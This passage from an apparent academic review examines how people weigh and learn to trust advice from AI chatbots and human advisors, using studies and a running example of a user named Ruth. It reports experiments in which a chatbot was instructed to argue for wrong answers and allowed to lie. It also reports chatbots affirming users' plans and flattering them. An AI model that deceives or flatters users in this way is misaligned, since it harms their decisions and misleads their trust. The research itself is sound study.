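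In a real conversation, unlike in all these experiments, the advisor can respond to the user's opinion. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant and some received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

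This result may overstate how heavily users discounted the advice, because the chatbot affirmed what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20, but when it suggested a sum in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors suggested. Maier and colleagues attribute this difference to the model adapting to the user's perspective. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how far users would have moved if the chatbot had disagreed with them.

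### Whether discounting protects users

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, defends discounting as a sensible habit. Participants would do better in the laboratory if they took more advice, but outside it, trusting too much can do them serious harm. The arithmetic partly supports this. When an advisor is three times as inaccurate as the person advised, fully adopting the advice triples that person's typical error, while moving 39% of the way toward it raises the error by only about a third.

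An increase of a third is still worse than ignoring the advice altogether. Al Hussari and colleagues likewise found that participants discounted poor advice but still made worse decisions than people who received none.

Discounting protects people without depriving them of good advice only if they discount bad advice much more than good. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, describes how people tend instead to average their own prediction with an algorithm's, using much the same weight every time, even when they have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

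People are more discerning about an advisor's motives. Oktar (2025) found that in financial, property and medical scenarios, people discounted advice when a selfish advisor stood to gain by misleading them, but discounted it less when the advisor seemed benevolent. This wariness helps protect people from a salesman on commission but may help less with an agreeable chatbot, because participants in the donation experiment who thought their advisor agreed with them more also tended to find it less manipulative.

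Discounting gives no protection when bad advice matches what the user already thinks. Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that she should join the start-up, and the chatbot's answer also amounts to 70%. She ends at 70% whether she gives its advice no weight, the usual 39% or full weight. If a better advisor had asked about the start-up's revenue and put the probability that she should join at 20%, a weight of 39% would have brought Ruth down only to about 50%, because her discounting would have blocked most of the warning.

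Advice that agrees with Ruth can also affect her without changing her mind. *Context of advice* describes work by Moussaïd and colleagues, who found that advice close to a person's first estimate did not change the estimate but made the person more confident in it. Greater confidence might lead Ruth to hand in her notice sooner or not ask anyone else, and a weight of advice would measure none of these effects.

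Discounting also does little to protect users who have no firm opinion. When participants knew nothing specific about the advisor, Bailey and colleagues found that they gave advice a weight of 35% on questions with a definite answer, but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasting a share price. People also discount advice less when a task is hard, for instance when the photograph is blurred. This is reasonable if the advisor knows more than they do, but people who find a question hard are also less able to notice bad advice, and those with no view have no first estimate to weigh it against. Levitt's coin toss swayed some undecided people even though they knew it was random.

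## Learning an advisor's accuracy with and without the right answers

People who trust an advisor too much at first might correct this as they use it. To test this without the influence of luck, psychologists ask participants questions that have definite answers, let an advisor help, and then either reveal or withhold the right answer. Participants who don't see the answers can't check the advisor directly and have to judge it by other means.

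### Judging an advisor without the answers

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the year of a historical event, then showed them an advisor's estimate and a range around it. Participants could judge advisors to some extent without learning the true dates. Jones and colleagues describe three cues that may have helped participants do this. A range as wide as 1100 to 2020 suggests the advisor is unsure. An estimate of 1450 for the signing of the US constitution suggests the advisor knows very little. An estimate of 1778 may jog a participant's memory enough to recognise it as roughly right.

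These cues help only if the advisor admits to being vague or the user already knows something about the subject. Ruth's chatbot told her "She sounds ready," without a number or a range, and that can't be absurd the way 1450 is.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Some of this unevenness is reasonable, since a user can learn more from one error than from one success, as Ruth did.

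Pescetelli and Yeung studied agreement between the advisor and the user, a cue that is available even when the answer is a plain yes or no. If Ruth is certain of an answer and the advisor contradicts her, she can be just as certain that the advisor is wrong, but she learns very little from a contradiction when she is only guessing. She can use her own confidence in place of the missing answer, giving the advisor credit for agreeing when she is sure and largely ignoring whether it agrees when she is not.

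For this to work, she has to be right more often than not. On a question with two possible answers, she and the advisor agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated,

rate of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is how often the user is right and b is how often the advisor is. The table applies this to the earlier good and poor chatbots, which are right on 90% and 60% of questions.

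| The user is right | Agreement with the good advisor | Agreement with the poor advisor | Questions needed for odds of 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% | 17 |
| 80% | 74% | 56% | 42 |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 406 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 30% | 34% | 46% | The poor advisor looks better |

A user's own mistakes make the evidence less reliable, just as luck did. Ruth is right on 60% of career questions, so she learns exactly as much from whether the chatbot agrees with her on one as she did from an outcome in the main example. She again needs 406 cases, but she could ask a chatbot 406 questions in a few weeks, without waiting for any outcomes. On payroll, where she might be right 95% of the time, 17 questions would be enough, though they would show her only how much the chatbot knows about payroll.

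The formula also assumes that the user and the advisor make their mistakes independently. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that people who judge advisors by agreement will overrate any advisor who shares their errors, which is likely when both rely on the same incomplete information. Everything Ruth's chatbot knows about the start-up came from her. If her former colleague exaggerated the company's prospects, she and the chatbot will probably be wrong together, and their agreement will look like confirmation. People who judge by agreement would also give the highest rating to an AI system that agrees with everyone, even if its advice was poor.

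Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea on 46 people, using their task with the two boxes of dots. Over 500 rounds, participants heard from each of four advisors about a hundred times. The advisors were recorded voices paired with photographs. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one advisor was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether she was right. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

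Both groups gave more weight to advisors who were more accurate and to those whose confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups, but with only 23 people in each, they could easily have missed a moderate one. On a questionnaire, the group without feedback also tended to favor these advisors, but too weakly to rule out chance.

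The conditions also favoured learning. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time on their own, and they made the advisors' errors independent of the participants'. Even then, an advisor who was right 80% of the time would have agreed with a typical participant in about 62% of rounds, and one who was right 60% of the time in about 54%. People have a fair chance of noticing that gap over a hundred encounters with each advisor, but not over four or five.

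### Chatbots with a good, mixed or bad record

A chatbot can also generate arguments for its answer, which might make the quality of its advice easier or harder to judge. Jones and colleagues studied this in four experiments with conversational advisors.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered thirty questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. Every question had two options. One asked whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its tenth-day size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). The questions were hard enough that students got only 49% right, about what random guessing would give.

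Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The instructions called the chatbot "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to lie.

In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. After each conversation, students submitted their new answer and learned the correct one. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the student and was right for about half the students in each group. To test what students had learned from the advisor's record, Jones and colleagues counted how many adopted its answer in this last conversation.

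They also made sure that students could not judge the advisor by how often it agreed with them. For the first four conversations, they chose two questions that the student had confidently answered correctly and two that the student had confidently got wrong. An advisor that was always right therefore agreed on the two correct answers and disagreed on the two mistakes, while one that was always wrong did the opposite, so both agreed twice and disagreed twice. Giving more weight to agreement on answers they were surer of didn't help students either, because they were highly confident about all four, at 91% on average.

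The second experiment repeated this procedure with 128 other students, who never learned the correct answers. The third randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not, and dropped the advisor with a mixed record. The table gives the share of students whom the advisor persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
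| Experiment 1, answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, answers shown | 67% | | 21% |
| Experiment 3, answers not shown | 38% | | 48% |

Students who saw the answers relied much more on an advisor that had been right than on one that had been wrong, but those who didn't see them made no reliable distinction. In Experiment 2, an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive to them as one that had been right every time. In Experiment 3, the advisor that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

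The rates in Experiment 3 are lower because Jones and colleagues changed the last question. In the first two experiments, they chose a question that the student was very unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%. About 40% of the students in Experiment 1 might have switched to the advisor's answer just by guessing again. In Experiment 3, they chose the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer.

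Two thirds of the students whose advisor had a perfect record therefore gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. They had good reason to listen when the advisor disagreed with them again, because it had twice corrected them when they were confidently wrong. Someone who correctly learns that an advisor is usually right will still follow it when it is wrong.

Half the participants in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint that named an answer as correct, with no reasons, instead of having a conversation. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, 17% overall compared with 42%, but the advisor's record affected persuasion in a similar way. When participants were shown the correct answers, hints persuaded 25% of them if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without the answers, the figures were 19% and 16%. Participants seem to have learned how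 well the advisor's answers predicted the correct ones, much as they might learn whether a fuel gauge is accurate. Jones and colleagues found no firm evidence that talking to the advisor made its record matter more.

### Rejecting a wrong answer without doubting the advisor

Students who never saw the answers could still somewhat distinguish true claims from false ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the advisor disagreed with them, the one that was always right persuaded them 83% of the time and the one that was always wrong 53% of the time. Yet in the fifth conversation, students whose advisor had always been wrong followed it as readily as anyone else did.

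Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was poor. That caution would have been sensible, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. An accuracy of 55% is close to the level in the earlier table at which agreement gives no information about the advisor, so the students would have learned very little from agreement even if the experimenters had not balanced it.

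This partly reconciles the result with Pescetelli and Yeung's. Their participants were usually right, met each advisor about a hundred times, and could use agreement as a guide. The students had none of these advantages. Together, the two studies show that people can learn an advisor's accuracy without the right answers when they already know a good deal about the subject.

Users who ask for advice often don't have the right answer. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI advisor could talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident in that answer, and 60% if they were 90% confident. People who were unsure followed true and false arguments about equally often.

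Conversation may make errors even harder to notice, because the advisor can defend an implausible answer. A chatbot that dates the US constitution to 1450, for example, can add a plausible-sounding story, whereas the date would count against an advisor that could only state it. When Jones and colleagues classified the contents of the conversations, flattery was the only feature of the advisor's opening message that predicted successful persuasion. They had not assigned flattery at random, so it may not have caused the persuasion.

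### Trust that starts high

Most students deferred to the advisor from the beginning, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved accurate. When students in Experiment 2 did not have the right answers, their reliance showed no systematic change from one conversation to the next. In Experiment 1, when students had the answers, the share of disagreements in which the always-wrong advisor persuaded them fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations, while the share for the always-right advisor rose from 80% to 95%.

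The fourth experiment looked at this more closely and compared AI advisors with human ones. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online; 263 made decisions and others served as advisors. The decision-makers discussed their questions with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant who had been given an answer to defend. Everyone saw the correct answers, and before the last question each advisor had been right either every time or half the time. The researchers didn't tell the decision-makers whether their advisor was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one.

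In the first conversation, before any advisor had a record, the AI advisor persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisors persuaded 50%. The AI advisor's rate was 90% after four correct answers, which was not reliably higher than at the start, and 55% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems tends to start high and then fall rather than grow.

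One comparison by Jones and colleagues complicates that conclusion. The advisors with perfect records had argued only for true answers in the first conversation, and true answers are easier to defend. When Jones and colleagues instead used as the baseline the first conversations of advisors with mixed records, who were equally likely to argue for true or false answers, the AI advisor's rate rose from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore increase people's trust somewhat, but they start with so much trust that it has little room to grow.

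Human advisors hardly benefited from a good record. They persuaded 51% of people after four correct answers and 45% after a mixed record. These advisors were ordinary participants who often didn't understand the answer they had to defend. Even when the answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, and one argued that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Someone who hears that and then learns that the advisor's answer was correct might reasonably think the advisor was lucky. The comparison is weak evidence of how people would respond to a doctor or a careers adviser with a good record.

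### Mistakes, deception and doubts that change little

After the last conversation in Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues also asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that the advisor's false statements were accidental and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. For the advisor that had always been wrong, the averages were 5.7 for accident and 5.9 for instruction. For the one that had always been right, they were 4.3 and 4.2. Students noticed that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was accidental or instructed. The researchers had told the advisor to argue for the wrong answers.

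The two explanations call for different responses. A user who believes that a chatbot is ignorant about investments can keep asking it about notice periods. If its makers designed it to steer her towards a sponsor's products, she would do better to consider which of its answers could earn them money, and its answers on easy topics are no safer than those on hard ones. She cannot tell from the errors alone which case she is in.

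Students also followed advisors that they said they doubted. In Experiment 1, they rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong advisor in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just adopted its answer. In Experiment 2, where nobody saw the right answers, students still thought that the advisor with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others, but they relied on all three equally. This is a problem for the fifth premise, that a revised opinion changes what people do next.

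The gap between students' doubts and their final answers may be a smaller problem than it looks. Students filled in the questionnaire after their final answer, so some of their doubts may have come too late to affect it. They were also close to guessing on the last question, and people with no view of their own may prefer even a doubtful argument to none. In Experiment 3, when students had views of their own and had seen the advisor fail four times, it persuaded 21% of them, which was not reliably more than would have switched by chance.

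### How far the quiz results carry over

Ruth's situation differs from this experiment in many ways. The students had five short conversations in one sitting about quiz questions that hardly mattered to them, and they earned nothing extra for being right, whereas Ruth may consult her chatbot for years about her own life. The students who saw the answers saw them immediately and could be certain they were correct. Jones and colleagues give career and financial advice as examples where feedback arrives late or depends on many things besides the advice.

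Their advisors also differed from ordinary chatbots, which mostly err by accident and often go along with the user. The researchers told the advisors which answer to defend and had them disagree on the last question every time.

An advisor that is wrong every time is far worse than anything people are likely to use, so students would be expected to learn something from seeing it fail four times in a row. The evidence that they can make finer distinctions is weaker. In Experiment 1, the gap between the advisor that was right half the time and the one that was never right could have been due to chance. It is striking that students without the answers failed to distinguish an always-wrong advisor from a better one, but they had only four conversations in which to notice the difference, and no useful pattern of agreement. An ordinary user has many more conversations, and may sometimes check a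 fact elsewhere or catch the chatbot contradicting itself. Jones and colleagues compared perfect feedback with none, so their experiments do not show how much people learn from such partial clues.

### Feedback on an AI system's predictions

When people see the right answers promptly, they can learn when to trust an advisor's confidence as well as whether the advisor is generally good. In the experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI system was in a response, judged whether the response was correct, and immediately found out. Over many rounds, they became better at telling when to trust the system's confidence. A user who has learned this can adjust for a system that is habitually overconfident.

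Feedback can also change how much people rely on an AI system without improving their decisions. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants gave a probability, saw the prediction of an AI system trained on such data, and could then revise their own. Some also saw an explanation of how the system worked, and some learned the outcome after each couple.

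Ahn and colleagues found that explanations had no robust effect on the weight of advice, although many designers had hoped they would win users' trust. Learning the results raised the weight of advice considerably more than explanations did. Yet participants' predictions hardly improved, even though the researchers had chosen a task at which AI systems do better than people. Participants who learned the results sometimes went further than the system recommended, as if a prediction of 70% meant 85%. At other times they moved away from its advice, especially after they had followed it on one couple and found that their own first guess had been closer.

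Participants who reacted this way treated a single result as if it settled whether the advice was right. If the system gives a couple a 70% chance and they never meet again, its prediction may still have been excellent, because three in ten such couples won't want a second date. The feedback in this study fell between correctness feedback and outcome feedback. Participants learned the result promptly and with certainty, but it depended partly on luck as well as on how good the prediction was. With only ten couples, much of what they reacted to must have been noise.

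### Good advice on easy questions first

In ordinary life, people get something like correctness feedback on easy questions, because they can check the advisor's answers themselves. They may then extend the trust they form this way to hard questions, whose answers they can't check. Researchers have studied this with human financial advisors, whose clients seldom learn whether a recommendation was sound.

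Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, showed 1,274 Australians videos of two actors playing financial advisers. On each of four topics, one adviser gave good advice and the other gave bad advice. Participants chose which advice to follow and earned an entry in a prize draw for each correct choice, but they learned the right answers only at the end. Two topics, paying off credit card debt and combining several retirement accounts into one, were easy for most people. The other two, spreading money across different shares and choosing an index fund with low fees, were harder. In a pilot test of the fees topic, almost half the people who heard the bad advice thought it was correct.

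Some advisers gave good advice on an easy topic, then bad advice on two hard ones, then good advice on another easy one. Participants rated them as just as trustworthy, competent and professional as advisers who were right every time. Other advisers were also right half the time, but gave bad advice on the easy topics and good advice on the hard ones. Participants trusted them less than all the others except the advisers who were always wrong.

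Much of this happened because participants could see the mistakes on easy topics but often missed those on hard ones, so an adviser who erred only on hard topics looked nearly faultless. The order of the advice also mattered. Participants who started with clearly bad advice rated the adviser lower than those who started with clearly good advice, even when the rest of the advice was much the same. The journal version of the study, *First Impressions Matter*, also reports that people more often follow advisers who give good advice before bad.

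Showing the label "Certified Financial Planner" beside an adviser's name also made participants about five percentage points more likely to follow the first recommendation they heard, whether it was good or bad. Such labels would help people if only good advisers could display them, but in an earlier trial, people ranked two invented qualifications above several real ones.

Clients outside the laboratory seem no better at judging. Agnew and colleagues cite a 2012 study by the Australian securities regulator, which recruited consumers to report on their meetings with financial advisers. More than 80% said they trusted the adviser they had met, but by the regulator's assessment only 5% had received good advice. They also cite a study in which researchers sent auditors to check what advisers recommended. Most of the auditors said they would use the advisers for their own investments, although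 they knew the advice had often been biased.

Agnew and colleagues use a model of how people treat unclear evidence to explain why early trust survives later mistakes. A client who can't tell whether a recommendation is good has learned nothing about the adviser from it, so she should leave her opinion of the adviser unchanged. In the model, some clients instead judge each unclear recommendation as it arrives by what they already think of the adviser, counting it as good if they favour the adviser and bad if they don't. Each unclear recommendation then strengthens the opinion they already had.

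The effect builds up quickly. Suppose, as before, that Ruth starts out 80% sure that her advisor is good and her sceptical friend only 20% sure. Suppose also that good advisors give good advice 75% of the time and poor ones 25% of the time, as Agnew and colleagues assumed. A piece of clearly good advice then multiplies the odds that the advisor is good by three, and a piece of clearly bad advice divides them by three. Both women now hear the same three recommendations, none of which they can judge. If each interprets them to suit her existing opinion, Ruth ends up 99% sure that the advisor is good and her friend 99% sure that it is poor, although neither has learned anything about it.

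*Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) used a similar experiment with 2,003 Australians and estimated that 63% of them read unclear advice as good when it came from the adviser they preferred. More impulsive people were more likely to do so. The model implied that a typical participant who favoured one adviser after a clear first recommendation would be willing to pay $176 more for an hour with that adviser than with the other. After three more recommendations, all unclear, the difference grew to $214.

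Nobody asked participants how they had interpreted each recommendation, so the 63% is an inference from their choices. The model also assumes each person either ignores unclear advice completely or treats it as full confirmation. Many probably fall in between, as Agnew and colleagues acknowledge. But their model predicted choices better when it allowed for this bias than when it assumed everyone ignored unclear advice.

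An adviser could exploit the bias deliberately by starting with advice that the client will recognise as good. With a chatbot, the same sequence can happen without anyone planning it. Ruth may have asked hers dozens of payroll questions and found the answers right when she checked them against what she knew. She had no way to check its later advice that the start-up fitted what she wanted. If she reads unclear advice as most of these participants apparently did, she would have counted that answer as another success and trusted the chatbot more by the time she resigned, before anything had happened to show whether it was right.

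## How people misread good and bad luck

The fourth premise is that people like Ruth correctly interpret the result when the start-up closes or thrives. In the main example, that means changing their minds by only about three percentage points after a single result. Experiments suggest that many people react much more strongly when they judge someone else's decision. When they have followed the advice themselves, they may even become more confident in a bad recommendation.

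### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means giving a result too much weight when judging a decision or an advisor. A result can be evidence, so people who take it into account aren't necessarily biased. To demonstrate the bias, researchers need a case in which the result should not affect the judgment at all.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

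Participants rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision. The physician faced the same 8% risk in both versions, so the ratings should have been the same. The ratings averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Most of the other cases showed a similar gap.

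| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician orders a test too inaccurate to affect the treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
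| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |

The participants were only 20 students, and each rated both versions of every case. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably hid some of the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. People rated the decision about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, which is a large difference for a psychology experiment. Even participants who said the outcome should not count rated the decision about 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success, although that estimate is imprecise.

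Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave 2,058 Americans a stricter version. The successful operation had carried an 8% risk of death and the fatal one only 2%, so the decision was easier to defend in the case that ended badly. Participants still rated it 1.66 on average after the success and 0.88 after the death, on the same scale from −3 to 3. When they answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. Toubia and colleagues also had a language model imitate each participant from that person's other answers. The imitations approved of the decision about equally in both cases, so simulated users may be a poor guide to how real ones react to bad luck.

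Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons for the bias. Judging decisions by their results is generally useful, but people may do it where it doesn't make sense. A death also draws attention to the arguments against operating, and these still seem strong when people try to imagine not knowing the result. People may also treat luck as a personal quality, as if some decision-makers could sense what was coming.

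The result of a rejected option can have a similar effect. When Baron and Hershey asked about monetary gambles, participants judged a choice more favorably if the rejected gamble turned out badly, even though they already knew the odds. If Ruth hears that the insurance company has laid off its payroll department, she may likewise give the chatbot too much credit, even though nobody could have foreseen the layoffs.

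### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how likely a known result was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that result more likely than people who didn't know. They were largely unaware that knowing the result had affected their judgment, so they overestimated how much they would have known beforehand.

Suppose that when Ruth resigned, she would have given the start-up a one-in-three chance of closing. If it closes and she then believes anyone could have predicted it, she shows hindsight bias. If she still thinks the chance was one in three but considers the recommendation foolish because the company closed, she shows outcome bias. Baron and Hershey could separate the two errors because they stated the probabilities. Nobody told Ruth the probabilities, so she may make both errors, blaming the chatbot for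 missing a danger that now seems obvious and also for the loss itself.

### When a result is fair evidence

Some decision analysts think results should play no part in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who compared a decision to a bet that people should judge by the stakes and the odds. Baron and Hershey themselves are less strict, arguing that the result is irrelevant if the person judging knows everything the decision-maker knew, but that it can be a clue to anything the decision-maker kept hidden. After a space shuttle accident, for instance, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision and set up an inquiry. They add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to lie about what they knew.

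Ruth is somewhere between these two situations. She can reread the conversation, so she knows what she told the chatbot and what reasons it gave. She can't see how well it judges small companies, or whether those reasons had much to do with its answer. Because its competence is hidden, she is right to think less of it after a failure, but only slightly.

Nobody can convert a drop of 0.9 on Baron and Hershey's scale into odds, but it is possible to calculate what an extreme overreaction would do. Suppose Ruth treats every good result as if it were a right answer and every bad result as if it were a wrong one. A good result then multiplies the odds that the chatbot is good by 1.5, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.25. Even a good advisor's recommendations turn out badly 42% of the time in the main example, so the average change in the log of the odds is

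0.58 × 0.405 − 0.42 × 1.386 = −0.347

After eight or nine outcomes, on average, she would be 95% sure that a good advisor was poor. She would reach the same verdict on a poor advisor only slightly sooner, after six or seven.

Overreacting to every result by the same factor would do less damage. If Ruth gave every result, good or bad, three times its proper weight, the evidence would still favour the same conclusion, and she would just become too sure of it too soon.

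### Paying for predictions of a coin toss

People can also read too much into a short run of success. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, tested this with an advisor that could not have any skill. They gave 378 students in Thailand and Singapore tokens worth real money to bet on five coin tosses. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer made each toss. Each student also had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one toss. They could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting, or open it free after the toss.

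The researchers divided the predictions so that about half the participants would get a correct prediction in the first round, about a quarter would get two in a row, and so on, however the coins landed. After four tosses, 23 people had received four correct predictions. Powdthavee and Riyanto credit the idea to the magician Derren Brown, who used it on television to give one person six winning horse-racing tips in a row.

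Fifty-five participants bought the first prediction before they had seen any results, and the main analysis excluded them. Among the rest, about 9% of those whose first prediction was correct bought the second, and 43% of those who had seen four correct predictions bought the fifth. Only about 1% to 4% of people who had seen both correct and incorrect predictions bought the next one. Most buyers then bet on the predicted outcome, and they tended to stake more than other participants. People who did well on a probability test were just as susceptible to a run of correct predictions.

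The 43% represents at most ten people, and some of them may have had a sensible reason to buy. Suppose a participant initially thought there was a 1% chance that the experimenters had found a trick that made her envelopes always right. After four correct predictions, Bayes' rule would raise this to 14%, and the fifth prediction would have a 57% chance of being correct. Seeing that prediction would then be worth 10 tokens to her if she planned to bet more than 72. Four wrong predictions could make the fifth just as valuable to someone who planned to bet against it, and 17% of people who had seen four wrong predictions bought the fifth.

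Powdthavee and Riyanto couldn't rule out that some participants suspected a trick. But when they asked participants in Singapore for their reasons, buyers with a perfect record mostly mentioned the record rather than a trick. Participants may also have wanted something other than information, such as being able to blame the envelope if they lost.

A later experiment with 750 students suggests that part of the problem was that people didn't know how the predictions came about. In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) showed some participants a diagram of how the predictions had been divided. The diagram made them less willing to pay after a run of correct predictions, but it had less effect when the 10 tokens went to a charity instead of the experimenters. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that some participants hoped giving to charity would keep their luck going.

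A popular chatbot can produce similar lucky runs without anyone arranging them. In the main example, 52% of a poor advisor's recommendations turn out well, so about 7% of users who follow four of them will see four good results. Among a million such users, about 73,000 could report a perfect record. A user who was 50% sure that the advisor was good before seeing those results should now be 61% sure. She is right to become more confident, unlike someone who received the envelopes, but four successes out of four may feel like much stronger evidence than that. She also can't see the users whose results were worse.

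### The same record from a person, an AI system or dice

The people who bought coin predictions did not know who or what had made them. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) studied whether people draw different conclusions from a record when they believe it belongs to an AI system. They recruited 900 people online and analysed 810 after leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records of eight attempts each, such as six successes and two failures, and said whether they would count on the next attempt to succeed.

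All participants saw the same records. One group believed the records came from AI models predicting share prices, another from people doing the same, and a third from rolls of dice. A roll succeeded if it beat a hidden threshold that stayed the same throughout the record. To measure how strongly people reacted, the researchers compared each mostly successful record with its mirror image, in which every success became a failure.

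| Supposed source of the record | Increase in counting on success when the record was mostly successful |
|---|---|
| Human forecaster | 61 percentage points |
| AI model | 56 percentage points |
| Dice | 30 percentage points |

The dice clearly differed from the other two sources. The smaller difference between people and AI is less certain, because it was statistically significant in one type of analysis but not in another. Participants also tended to expect dice to fail after a run of successes, as if a failure were due. This gambler's fallacy was much weaker with human and AI forecasters.

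Participants reacted least to the dice records, even though these were probably the most informative. If all thresholds from one to six were equally likely, six successes in eight rolls would imply about a 70% chance of success on the next roll. Predicting whether a share will rise tomorrow is close to guessing, so eight such predictions are weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Participants seem to have looked for skill in people and AI systems and overlooked that a die with an easy target also succeeds more often.

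This doesn't prove that participants overreacted to the forecasters, because Herold and colleagues did not test whether the conclusions were correct. Participants could also answer only yes or no, so someone who thought success was 51% likely would give the same answer as someone who was certain. The experiment does suggest that people read an AI system's record much as they read a person's. In a final round, 47% of participants who had mostly guessed wrong about the AI's records chose the AI again, compared with 65% of those who had mostly guessed right, although the researchers had largely arranged who would do well.

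### Results of advice already followed

Participants in Baron and Hershey's experiment judged strangers' decisions, whereas Ruth has to judge advice she acted on. Experiments on reward learning, in which people learn by trial and error which choices bring rewards, suggest that following a recommendation can change how people weigh its results.

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (2009), Doll and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of symbols, each of which won with a fixed probability. They falsely told participants that one symbol was especially likely to win, and participants kept favouring it even though their own results should have taught them otherwise. The instruction apparently altered what they learned from those results. A model in which people gave extra weight to the symbol's wins and too little to its losses described the choices better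 than one in which they learned the true odds but followed the instruction anyway.

Biele and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The neural basis of following advice* (2011). One piece of advice, given before the task began, had a lasting influence on how people learned. The best explanation was that people added a bonus to every result of the recommended option, so its wins felt better and its losses less bad. Brain scans showed a matching pattern in areas that respond to reward.

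A bonus of this kind differs from ordinary optimism because experience does not correct it. Reward-learning models usually assume that people update an estimate after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

Suppose the recommended option succeeds 50% of the time, the alternative succeeds 55% of the time, and the learning rate is 0.1. A user who starts out believing that the recommended option succeeds 70% of the time overestimates it by 20 points. Each result removes a tenth of the remaining error on average, so after 20 results her estimate is only about 2 points too high and she can see that the alternative is better. If she instead adds a bonus of 10 points to every result, her estimate settles around 60%, and she will prefer the worse option however long she continues.

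Biele and colleagues also defend the bonus. In their computer simulations, learners who used it earned more than learners who only began with high expectations. The bonus can keep people from giving up on a good recommendation after early bad luck, so it may be a useful habit when most advice is good. It is harmful when the advice is poor.

In *How initial confirmatory experience potentiates the detrimental influence of bad advice* (2013), Staudinger and Büchel reported that bad advice did more harm when people's first results happened to support it. If the start-up wins a large customer in Ruth's first month, she might treat each later setback as temporary, when a colleague whom no one had encouraged to join would start looking for another job.

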